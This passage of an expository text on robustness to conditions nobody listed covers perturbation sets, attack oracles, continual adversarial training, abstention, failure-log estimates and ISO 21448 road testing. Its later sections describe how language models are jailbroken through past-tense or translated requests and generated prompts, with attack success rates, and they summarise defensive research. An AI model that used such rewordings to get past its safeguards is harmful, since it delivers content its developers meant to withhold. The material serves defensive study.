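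Other results also suggest that the content of the data matters more for robustness than its quantity. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Robustness to new conditions may therefore require new kinds of images, even though more images of the same kind improve accuracy.

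If so, broad data serves much the same purpose as a wider perturbation set, and it can also include French shop fronts, which no edit produces, and factors that nobody thought to list. However, it makes safety claims harder to support. An engineer can check whether a given fog density lies inside a perturbation set, because the set's boundary is explicit, but nobody can inspect a billion pictures to find out whether enough of them show a muddy lens. Training on pictures also involves no search for the worst case, so the network may fail on some versions of a factor even when that factor is present in the data.

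Newer models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These included standard versions of CLIP and six "robust" versions that other researchers had further trained against adversarial changes. The robust versions had comparable accuracy on ImageNet but did worse than standard CLIP on other natural images. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, such as a handwritten note naming something else. SigLIP2, a newer family with different training data and a different loss, did best overall, and Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied data may be the reason.

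The result on misleading labels is more informative for a road sign, since a sticker is a common change that no small norm ball contains. Taori and colleagues found that, among the older models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. If something similar holds for CLIP, a slight loss of ordinary accuracy could explain much of the robust versions' deficit on ImageNet-A.

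Standard CLIP's accuracy fell to 38.3% on generated images of animals, made from prompts such as one about green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. Jia and colleagues had evolved these prompts to cause errors, so the figure does not estimate how often CLIP would fail on ordinary photographs. It does show that a search can still find failures in a model trained on broad data.

### What the natural test sets leave out

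Natural test sets also omit factors. *ImageNet-X* (2022) notes that synthetic corruptions are unlikely to capture changes in pose, lighting, scale or background. Researchers collected natural images partly for this reason, but each collection varies only what its makers thought of or happened to encounter. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still relies on four standard ones: ImageNetV2 for a fresh sample of photographs, ImageNet-Sketch for drawings, ImageNet-R for renditions, and ImageNet-A for photographs that earlier networks found difficult. None systematically varies weather, dirt on the lens or the age of the camera. The shop fronts cover one country outside North America and two earlier years, and the blurry photographs include only those someone had described as blurry.

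Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts would remain a concern even if models handled all the shifts in their study perfectly. They name one important omission, the uneven representation of different groups of people and parts of the world.

All these ImageNet test sets also use ImageNet's existing classes, so they can't show how a model handles an object that didn't exist when those classes were chosen. The bird networks trained on exactly the species in each test, so they could still misidentify a bird outside its usual range. Reviewers removed photographs whose labels they couldn't confirm, which makes the scores more reliable but also excludes half-hidden and badly lit objects that a camera on the road would record.

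No test set shows how often each condition occurs in a particular deployment. ObjectNet's photographs show objects in people's homes, in positions its makers requested, so a model's error rate on them cannot serve as the error rate on unlisted inputs in the earlier calculation for a fleet of cars. Stationary microphones come closer to providing such a figure because they record whatever sounds occur nearby, but only at the sites and in the seasons someone chose.

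## Learning and measuring when the perturbation set is unknown

Perturbation sets and test collections contain only conditions that somebody chose or happened to record. Some methods try to avoid choosing these conditions in advance. A learning algorithm can discover harmful changes from attacks on its own classifier, or a designer can repair the model whenever a new kind of failure appears. But some of these methods still rely on a list of changes hidden in another component, and others detect a factor only after it has caused errors.

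### Learning from an attacker's answers

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, replaced the description of the set with an attacker that the learning algorithm can query. In the ideal case, the attacker is a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier $g$ and an image $x$ with label $y$, the oracle either confirms that $g$ gives the label $y$ to every image in $S(x)$ or returns an image in $S(x)$ that $g$ gets wrong. The algorithm receives only these answers, not $S(x)$ itself.

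Their simplest algorithm goes through the training images one at a time and queries the oracle about each. Whenever the oracle returns an image that the current classifier mislabels, an online learner revises the classifier using the image's correct label. The algorithm stops once it gets through all the training images without an error. It is certain to stop only if the online learner can make a limited number of mistakes, and this limit depends on how varied the available classifiers are.

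The Littlestone dimension measures that variety. A Littlestone tree for a class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers has an input at each branching point and one branch for each answer. For every path from top to bottom, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ gives exactly the answers along that path. The dimension, $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$, is the number of inputs on each path of the deepest such tree.

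Suppose a car rates fog density from 1 to 4 and has to learn the highest density at which its camera is reliable. The class contains four classifiers, one for each possible cut-off. This table gives a Littlestone tree for it:

| Reliable at density 3? | Next question | Answer | Cut-off that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reliable at density 4? | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Reliable at density 4? | No | 3 |
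| No | Reliable at density 2? | Yes | 2 |
| No | Reliable at density 2? | No | 1 |

Every path needs a different classifier, and a tree with three questions per path would need eight, so the dimension is 2. An adversary can force two mistakes by asking about density 3, declaring the learner's answer wrong whatever it was, and doing the same with the next question, because one cut-off still fits everything the adversary said. The learner can make at most two mistakes by always giving the answer most of the remaining cut-offs support, because each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. In 1987 Nick Littlestone described an algorithm that never makes more than $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ mistakes on any sequence of inputs that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels correctly.

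The dimension is about $\log_2 n$ for $n$ cut-offs. It is infinite for a continuous range of cut-offs, because the adversary can always ask about a density between the ones already settled. Ordinary learning from random examples requires only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension for cut-offs is 1, however many there are.

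The oracle can return at most $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ errors, so with $m$ training images the algorithm needs about $m \cdot \mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ queries. To bring the robust error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

training images, provided that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ withstands every change in the set. Montasser and colleagues also proved that if the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no limited number of queries is enough for every perturbation set. In 2019 they had shown that a finite VC dimension suffices when the algorithm can read the set. An algorithm can therefore learn continuous cut-offs robustly from a written set but not from queries alone, so doing without the description has a real cost.

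### The set inside the oracle

Montasser and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify the perturbation set inside a perfect oracle, and that perfect oracles are generally intractable even for simple sets. An oracle programmed with only fog and snow will never return an image of a muddy sign. Oracles do make it easier to defend against several sets, because designers can call one oracle after another without changing the learning algorithm.

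Real attacks such as projected gradient descent sometimes miss errors, so Montasser and colleagues also considered an imperfect oracle. The algorithm keeps each classifier until an attack succeeds, then updates it, and returns the first classifier that survives a long enough run of attacks. If the Littlestone dimension is 10, the algorithm tries at most 11 classifiers. Surviving 540 attacks in a row is then enough to be 95% sure that the final classifier's error rate is at most 1%, and the whole process takes at most 5,940 attacks.

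But this 1% applies only to future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker doesn't improve. Such a figure can mean little. For example, the model that Maini and colleagues trained on the L1 ball alone had learned to withstand only one search algorithm.

The online version needs neither a perturbation set nor a practice attacker. A real attacker, who knows the current classifier, changes images from an ordinary stream. After each successful attack, the learner sees the changed image, learns its correct label and updates. Each success counts as a mistake by an online learner, so Littlestone's algorithm makes at most $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ mistakes in total, though they occur in actual use. This bound holds for any sequence of changes, including mud and other factors that nobody listed, as long as some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all the changed images correctly.

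How many errors this could mean is very uncertain. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class there are images on which any learner, even one that knows their distribution exactly, can suffer at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(T - 1)$$

successful attacks, where $T$ is the largest number of cut-off classifiers that the class contains as a special case. For a class made up of $n$ cut-offs, $T = n$, and this is about half the upper bound. For other classes they could prove only that $T$ is at least $\log_2 \mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$, rounded down. If the Littlestone dimension is 65,536, the guaranteed minimum may be as low as two attacks, while the upper bound is 65,536.

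The Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers, so for a neural network with 25 million 32-bit weights the upper bound is 800 million. The true dimension may be far lower, but a guarantee of at most 800 million misread signs is of little use. Nobody can run Littlestone's algorithm on such a network, and Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods may not be easy to implement yet.

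The bound also assumes that the learner updates after every error. Suppose a fleet meets 300 muddy signs a day, misreads 60% of them and installs updates once a week. It will make 1,260 errors before the first update, rather than the one error that the bound assumes.

### Updating a deployed model

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) includes this delay in its definition of the problem. At any time, the defender knows a set of attacks and wants a low loss under the worst of them. When the defender discovers a new attack, the model is allowed a higher loss during a grace period, then has to meet the stricter limit again.

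Their method starts with adversarial training on one known attack for 100 passes through the data, then trains for only 10 more passes for each new attack. Training on the new attack alone can make the model less robust to the old ones, so the most successful versions also keep training on earlier attacks. One of these uses a rule by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein that picks an attack for each batch and is more likely to pick attacks on which the model has recently done badly.

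Dai and colleagues add a penalty in both stages:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{z \in S(x)} \|h(x) - h(z)\|_2\Big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's list of class scores, $S(x)$ is the perturbation set of the attack in use, and the average is over the training images. The penalty is small if no permitted change moves the scores far. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these largest movements under each attack, plus a term for sampling error. This bound does not require one attack's set to contain the other's, as the bound that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022 does. Both bounds depend on a quantity that the defender cannot measure before discovering the new attack.

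The next table follows one model on CIFAR10, with the penalty and the replay rule. It gives accuracies in per cent.

| Stage | L2 | Warps | L-infinity | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on L2 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| After the update for warps | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| After the update for L-infinity | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
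| After the update for recolouring | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

In the most impressive result, shown in the first row, the penalty raised the initial model's accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% on warps and from 1.2% to 31.3% against all four attacks together. It also doubled training time and lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 91.2% to 89.4%. The penalty reduced forgetting as well. When Dai and colleagues updated a model on warps alone, its accuracy on L2 changes fell by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 points with it.

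The updates themselves achieved less, with three of them raising accuracy against all four attacks from 31.3% to 34.9%. The update for warps more than halved accuracy on L-infinity changes, so during the second grace period the model was more vulnerable to the newly discovered attack than it would have been without the first fix.

Retraining from scratch on all four attacks with the maximum method gave 37.4% and took 61 hours, while the initial training and all three updates took 27 hours in total. On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, retraining did better than updating, so the main advantage of updating is speed.

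Each update in the table took about three hours, on very small images. The full period of exposure is longer, because the grace period starts only when the defender discovers the attack, which may be months after its first use if the attacker publishes nothing. Dai and colleagues' method depends on detecting such attacks, which they leave to future work.

Models also had limited protection against attacks that had not yet been discovered. Models trained on a single norm ball were tested against twelve kinds of attack. In the main comparison, the model trained with the best combination of attack and penalty classified only 8.4% of images correctly under every attack, although average accuracy per attack was around 50%.

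Natural variation adds another delay. In these experiments, every new attack comes as a working program that can produce unlimited training images, but a fleet that encounters mud has only a few photographs of it. Engineers have to write a parameterized family of mud perturbations, or collect enough pictures to learn one, before this kind of update can begin.

### Declining unfamiliar inputs

A model that declines inputs it cannot handle could limit the damage before anyone discovers a new factor. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a classifier to be unsure about changed images. The attack used in training looks for the change $\delta$ in an L-infinity ball that makes the classifier most confident of a wrong label. The classifier then learns a target that mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

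$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1 - \lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)\right)^{10}$$

where $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the correct label. At half the permitted size, $\lambda$ is already down to about 0.001, so the target is almost complete uncertainty. The idea is that low confidence at the edge of the ball will continue beyond it. Confident answers are harder to extend in this way, because the right answer eventually changes.

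Once trained, the classifier declines every input on which its highest confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier declines at most 1% of the unchanged images it would otherwise get right. The networks with ordinary adversarial training could decline inputs under the same rule. The table gives error rates in per cent under the worst of several attacks, and declined images do not count as errors. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

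| Change | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, size used in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L-infinity, twice that size | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

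Calibration helped a great deal against L2 and L1 changes, which neither network had trained on. On CIFAR10, however, it failed when the L-infinity changes were doubled in size. All these figures depend on how good the attacks were, because none is backed by a proof. On SVHN, the most successful single attack caused errors on 23.6% of images, and all the attacks together on 39.1%, which suggests that further attacks might find more errors.

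On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the calibrated network's error rate was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network without adversarial training. But this rate leaves out declined images, and the 1% limit on declined inputs applies only to unchanged images, so a network could reach the same error rate while declining most of the foggy ones. Anyone who only wants to keep a sign from being recognized can also succeed by making the classifier unsure enough to decline it.

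Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee, and its size is easier to judge with numbers. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, and suppose the algorithm receives $n$ labelled training inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from deployment, $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the rate of declined inputs on $P$ at most $\epsilon^*$, where

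$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For a class with $d = 10$, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition, guaranteeing at most 2% errors and 1% declined inputs takes about 14 million training inputs and as many from deployment. Halving both rates takes more than four times as much data, and a lower bound shows that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. These results assume that the class contains a perfect classifier. If its best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and declined inputs much below the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.

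The share of inputs declined in deployment depends on the training data. If a kind of input is at most $\Lambda$ times as common in deployment as in training, declined inputs of that kind make up at most $\Lambda\epsilon^*$ of all deployment inputs. If conditions have become up to five times as common and $\epsilon^*$ is 1%, that limit is 5%. There is no such limit for mud that never appeared in training, and Montasser and colleagues object that the classifier may decline most test inputs if they are adversarial.

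The two methods also differ in how they handle an attacker who keeps resubmitting one misclassified input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this defeats any method that fixes its rule for declining before it sees the test inputs. A calibrated classifier with a set threshold is one such method. Their algorithm examines the inputs as a group, so a thousand copies of one image stand out. But it has to wait for a batch, so it would not suit a car at a junction, which must act on each input immediately.

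However, they suggest that a detector of offensive images could give instant answers and also run the slower check once a day, flagging suspicious groups for people to inspect. A fleet could do the same overnight. If the check flagged a group of muddy signs in the day's pictures, engineers would learn of a problem they have to discover before they can make an update.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

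Engineers can also use a log of failures to estimate how much is still undiscovered. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If engineers sort $N$ failures into types and $n_1$ of those types have occurred exactly once, the estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new type is $n_1/N$. With 400 logged failures and 12 types seen once, this probability is 12/400, or 3%.

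To see why, shuffle the log and look at whichever failure ends up last. Its type is missing from the other 399 exactly if that type occurred once, which has a probability of 12/400. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, it should be new about as often. In symbols, with $p_i$ for the probability that a failure is of type $i$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{N-1}$$

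and the right-hand side is the chance that failure number $N$ is of a type absent from the first $N-1$. The reasoning requires no assumption about how many types exist. A count of 12 can easily be off by several through chance alone, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

The estimate also implies that if engineers fixed every logged type perfectly and changed nothing else, about 3% of the failures would remain. For a fleet that misreads 3.95% of a million signs a day, as in the earlier error calculation, that is about 1,200 misread signs a day, all of types missing from the log. The estimate counts failures without weighing their harm, so some of these may be far more dangerous than any in the log.

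All of this assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the logged ones. If the log covers May to September, the estimate is valid for more summer driving. If snow causes 40% of failures in December, the first failure that month has at least a 40% chance of being a kind not in the log. Updating the model also changes the source. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the model failed on many more L-infinity changes after it was updated for warps, so a log from before the update would no longer have described the model in use.

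Clustered failures can make the estimate much too low even if the climate and the model stay the same. Suppose the 400 failures happened in 60 episodes, each on one day in one place. If one morning of volcanic ash caused 50 of them, ash counts as a type seen 50 times, although it occurred in only one episode. If 20 types have occurred in just one episode, the chance that the next episode brings a new type is about 20/60, or 33%. The 3% estimate for the next failure and the 33% estimate for the next episode can both be right, but someone planning for the next episode needs the 33% estimate.

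The estimate is meaningless against an adversary, because the attacker decides whether the next failure will be new, regardless of the 12 types seen once. Someone with a reliable attack will repeat it, so every failure will be of a known type. If the defender fixes that weakness, the attacker will look for another, and the next failure will be new.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts failures into types. An engineer who uses only "weather", "dirt" and "damage" will probably find no type that occurred once and report 0%. Another who records the position of every splash of mud will have 400 types, each seen once, and report 100%. If five of the 12 rare types are forms of dirt on the lens, merging them into one leaves seven and lowers the estimate from 3% to 1.75%. A team that wants a low estimate can therefore get one by merging categories, without changing the model.

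Someone could choose the categories before looking at the log, or have two people sort the failures separately and report both results. A better definition would put two failures in the same type if training on one also corrects the other. Engineers can test this by retraining, though doing so for every pair of candidate types would take a lot of compute. This definition also fits the purpose of the estimate, since a failure that an existing repair covers does not need a new parameter in the threat model. No definition helps with failures that nobody noticed, such as a stop sign misread at an empty junction, because they never enter the log.

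## Writing threat models for safety claims

A manufacturer has to argue that a system is safe before selling it, when there is no log of failures from use. It has to specify which conditions the system withstands and explain why the risk from all the others is acceptable. Carmakers have an international standard for this, which treats unknown conditions separately from known ones. The problem is harder for developers of language models, because people deliberately search for requests that the training missed.

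### The conditions in which a car may drive

An operational design domain is the list of conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive itself, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the standard's definition as "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". Manufacturers can remove conditions from this list as well as add them. If a camera fails in fog with less than 150 metres of visibility, the manufacturer can exclude such fog instead of training on it, but the car then has to detect the fog and hand over control or stop safely.

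A factor missing from the maker's list, such as mud on the lens, causes trouble whether the list names only forbidden conditions or only permitted ones. In the first case, the car may drive with a muddy lens although nobody tested that condition. In the second, driving with a muddy lens is forbidden, but the car cannot detect the mud.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard for cars that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or inadequate performance by a sensor or algorithm. Its introduction lists a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs and environmental conditions among the causes, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The goal is the absence of unreasonable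 risk, not of all errors. The standard covers weather, wear and foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a car that reads road signs, the four classes might contain these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain | Dense fog that hides the lettering |
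| Unknown | A new sign design that the car happens to read correctly | Volcanic ash on the lens |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the standard's original contribution. Known and unknown unsafe scenarios need different evidence. Engineers can test sensors, planning software and the whole vehicle in known scenarios, but they cannot write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods. The case for a low unknown risk has to rest on statistics, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains.

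### How far to drive without an event

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the statistical argument from the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake. The hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. The system passes only if it brakes wrongly no more often per kilometre than human drivers have rear-end collisions, according to traffic statistics. This maximum acceptable rate is $A_H$.

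If wrong braking occurs independently and at a constant rate $R$, the chance of no event in $\tau$ kilometres is $e^{-R\tau}$. To keep the chance of passing an unacceptable system below $\alpha$, the test cars must drive

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

kilometres without a single event. For $\alpha = 5\%$, $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3. If human drivers had one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, an invented figure, the cars would need 6 million kilometres without wrong braking. After one event the test has failed, and the engineers may not simply keep driving, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. The test is also hard on good systems, since one with a tenth of the acceptable rate would still fail about 26% of the time.

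This argument needs no list of conditions. If mud makes the system brake wrongly often enough to matter, the test is likely to reveal it whether or not anyone thought of mud. Worst-case training on a written set offers nothing comparable. However, Betschinske and colleagues point out that the test drives must sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, for instance through a suitable choice of routes. Six million kilometres in dry summer weather provide no evidence about snow. The argument also assumes that events are independent, which is false when one cloud of ash affects a whole city.

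The other obstacle is the distance the cars would have to drive. If the acceptable rate were one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres, the test would require 600 million kilometres. A hundred cars that each covered 100,000 kilometres a year would take 60 years, and after each software change it would be unclear whether the earlier kilometres still counted. Betschinske and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of test infeasible for highly automated vehicles.

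Engineers can shorten the test by using the fact that most wrong braking does no harm. The acceptable rate of wrong braking is

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C \mid E)\,P(E \mid HB)}$$

where $P(E \mid HB)$ is the probability that a wrong braking happens where it could do harm, $P(C \mid E)$ the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and $P(S \mid C)$ the probability that the result is severe enough to count. With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the product is 0.03, and the required distance drops from 6 million kilometres to 180,000. The saving is only as reliable as these three estimates, which can depend on the system under test.

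Another method splits the failure rate into the frequency of a trigger and the probability of failure when the trigger occurs. For fog, a team could measure how often cars encounter it and then test the camera on foggy images alone. This works only for a trigger that somebody has named, so it can't shorten the search for unlisted factors.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and routes chosen to be difficult. They concluded that every method had a significant shortcoming and that nothing could fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective. Continental, which supplies driving systems, funded the work.

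### Disputes over ISO 21448

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour". Yet ISO 21448 uses the term to define a hazard, and uses hazards to define its main goal. Two manufacturers could therefore drive the same 6 million kilometres and count different events as hazardous behaviour.

Researchers also describe the goal for unknown scenarios differently. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* treats the goal as minimizing the number of unknown hazardous scenarios and argues that fewer of them means lower risk. But *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that the size of a class in the standard represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A team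 could discover fifty rare scenarios but remove very little of the risk if it misses one common scenario. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives a better criterion for stopping, which is that no unreasonable risk remains, even if some unknown hazardous scenarios do.

The 2023 review adds that, for full automation, the standard implicitly requires generated scenarios to cover the real world. If so, a safety case based on simulated scenarios has the same difficulty as a perturbation set. Road tests don't require a list of scenarios, but they must still sample roads and seasons fairly.

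### Prompts that the training data missed

Jailbreaking a language model means wording a request so that the model produces content its developers trained it to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training against this. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that models which resist elaborate attacks may still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. These reworded requests are ordinary sentences rather than inputs that a search algorithm optimized against one model.

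Their explanation is that training reduces the wrong error. Let $q$ be the distribution, in natural language, of prompts paired with harmful responses. The quantity that matters, $R_{\text{pop}}$, is the usual worst-case loss averaged over $q$, where the permitted change $\delta$ alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. Replacing $q$ with a fixed collection of prompts causes one error, and failing to find the worst $\delta$ for each prompt causes another. Developers put their effort into reducing the second. The model then becomes robust close to each collected prompt, but a rewording can lie far from all of them.

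To fill the gaps, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a response, the model can propose many different prompts that might have led to it. They selected 16 effective prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful request and trained the target model to refuse them under worst-case changes $\delta$. They limited the number of search steps but set no practical limit on the size of $\delta$. The set of prompts covered by the training is therefore not explicitly defined, so an engineer can't check whether it includes a particular prompt.

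They also proved a bound. Suppose the worst-case loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between real and generated prompts for the same response, measured by the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any group of prompts. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \leq 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the loss on generated prompts. If 5% of the real prompts for every response were in the past tense and the generator never produced any, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.05. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the real distribution. The bound also leaves out the selection of 16 prompts and the restriction to 100 kinds of request. Above all, it concerns an average over prompts, and an attacker can use only the 5% that the generator missed.

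The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against Llama3-8B, an openly available model. In the last column, a request counts as successful if any attack succeeded, including one that only repeated the original prompt many times.

| Training | Optimized text | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
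| Worst-case changes to fixed prompts | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT, an earlier method with mixed attacks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts without worst-case changes | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Both together | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The combined method more than halved the overall attack success rate of the best earlier method, and lowered it from 75% to 18% on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Neither half of the method was enough alone. But nearly all the advantage comes from the diffusion prompts, and the attackers in that test generated their prompts the same way as the training data. On the other attacks, MixAT did about as well or better. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, so their results support the explanation but don't show that the method fixes the failures that motivated it.

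The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 candidate prompts per request stopped 39% of the diffusion attacks. Training on one effective prompt per request stopped 46%, and training on 16 effective ones stopped 78%. The trained model also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions. Its score on a test of questions that only sound dangerous fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same score as after training on fixed prompts.

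An image classifier that is robust over all images must give them all the same label, but a language model that never produces harmful content, whatever the prompt, can still give different answers to harmless questions. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts as possible triggers and do not require changes to a prompt to preserve its meaning. The difficulty is then in defining harmful content. In their tests, an automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as harmful.

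### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Researchers disagree about how much new attacks differ from known ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* takes the view that real jailbreaks evolve and often fall outside a fixed training set, so its method simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes instead that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from earlier ones. A skill here is a general persuasive or disguising technique, not a complete attack. The researchers extracted skills from 32 papers on attacks, published over two years, and compressed them into a small dictionary of basic techniques. In a dictionary of this kind, a list of numbers $v$ represents an attack technique, and a sum with only a few non-zero weights $c_j$ approximates it:

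$$v \approx \sum_j c_j\, d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a dictionary entry. To test the idea on later attacks, they checked how well combinations of earlier skills accounted for attacks that the dictionary had not included. A few earlier skills were usually enough, and the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary grew. They then trained models on varied combinations of skills. This made the models more robust to unseen attacks, including some that extend over several turns of conversation, without a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. Covering more skills helped more than adding data alone.

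If the hypothesis is right, a designer could cover many future attacks by listing techniques and composing them. For example, 50 techniques give 20,875 combinations of one, two or three, and a developer can sample from these without listing each one as a separate attack. Composing fog with mud has the same advantage over a union of the two.

The evidence for recombination depends on how broadly the researchers define a skill. If their dictionary of skills had an entry as broad as "present the request as something harmless", almost any attack would count as old. A change of tense would count as new only if the dictionary had no entry like "place the request at a distance in time". It is also easier to explain an attack with known skills after seeing it than to prepare for it, so the training results are more persuasive than the explanations. Published attacks often build on one another, so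 they may look more alike than attacks by people who do not publish.

Even if most new attacks are recombinations, an attacker can concentrate on the exceptions. The hypothesis is most useful as a prediction that developers can keep testing. They can freeze the dictionary on a given date and record what share of later successful attacks it fails to explain.

### Proofs about a model of the world

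A proof can cover every case in a set, including those that no test would reach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety claims for advanced AI on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

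For an automated car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe other road users, the weather, the road layout and the car's own parts. Where people are too unpredictable to model exactly, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification for each one. This is a perturbation set for actions instead of pixels, and choosing its size is similarly difficult. If the set lets pedestrians leap in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can satisfy the specification, but if the set is too small, the proof doesn't cover some things that people do.

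One objection is that the world is too complex to model adequately. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a proven property still holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and ten steps a second, the bound is 96% for an hour of driving and 75% for eight hours. But the proof cannot supply $\epsilon$. Someone has to estimate how often reality departs from the model, which again requires accounting for factors the model doesn't list.

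They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true of such a system, although people might not be able to read and check its model. The argument does not show that mud can be modeled accurately, because mud causes accidents without any planning.

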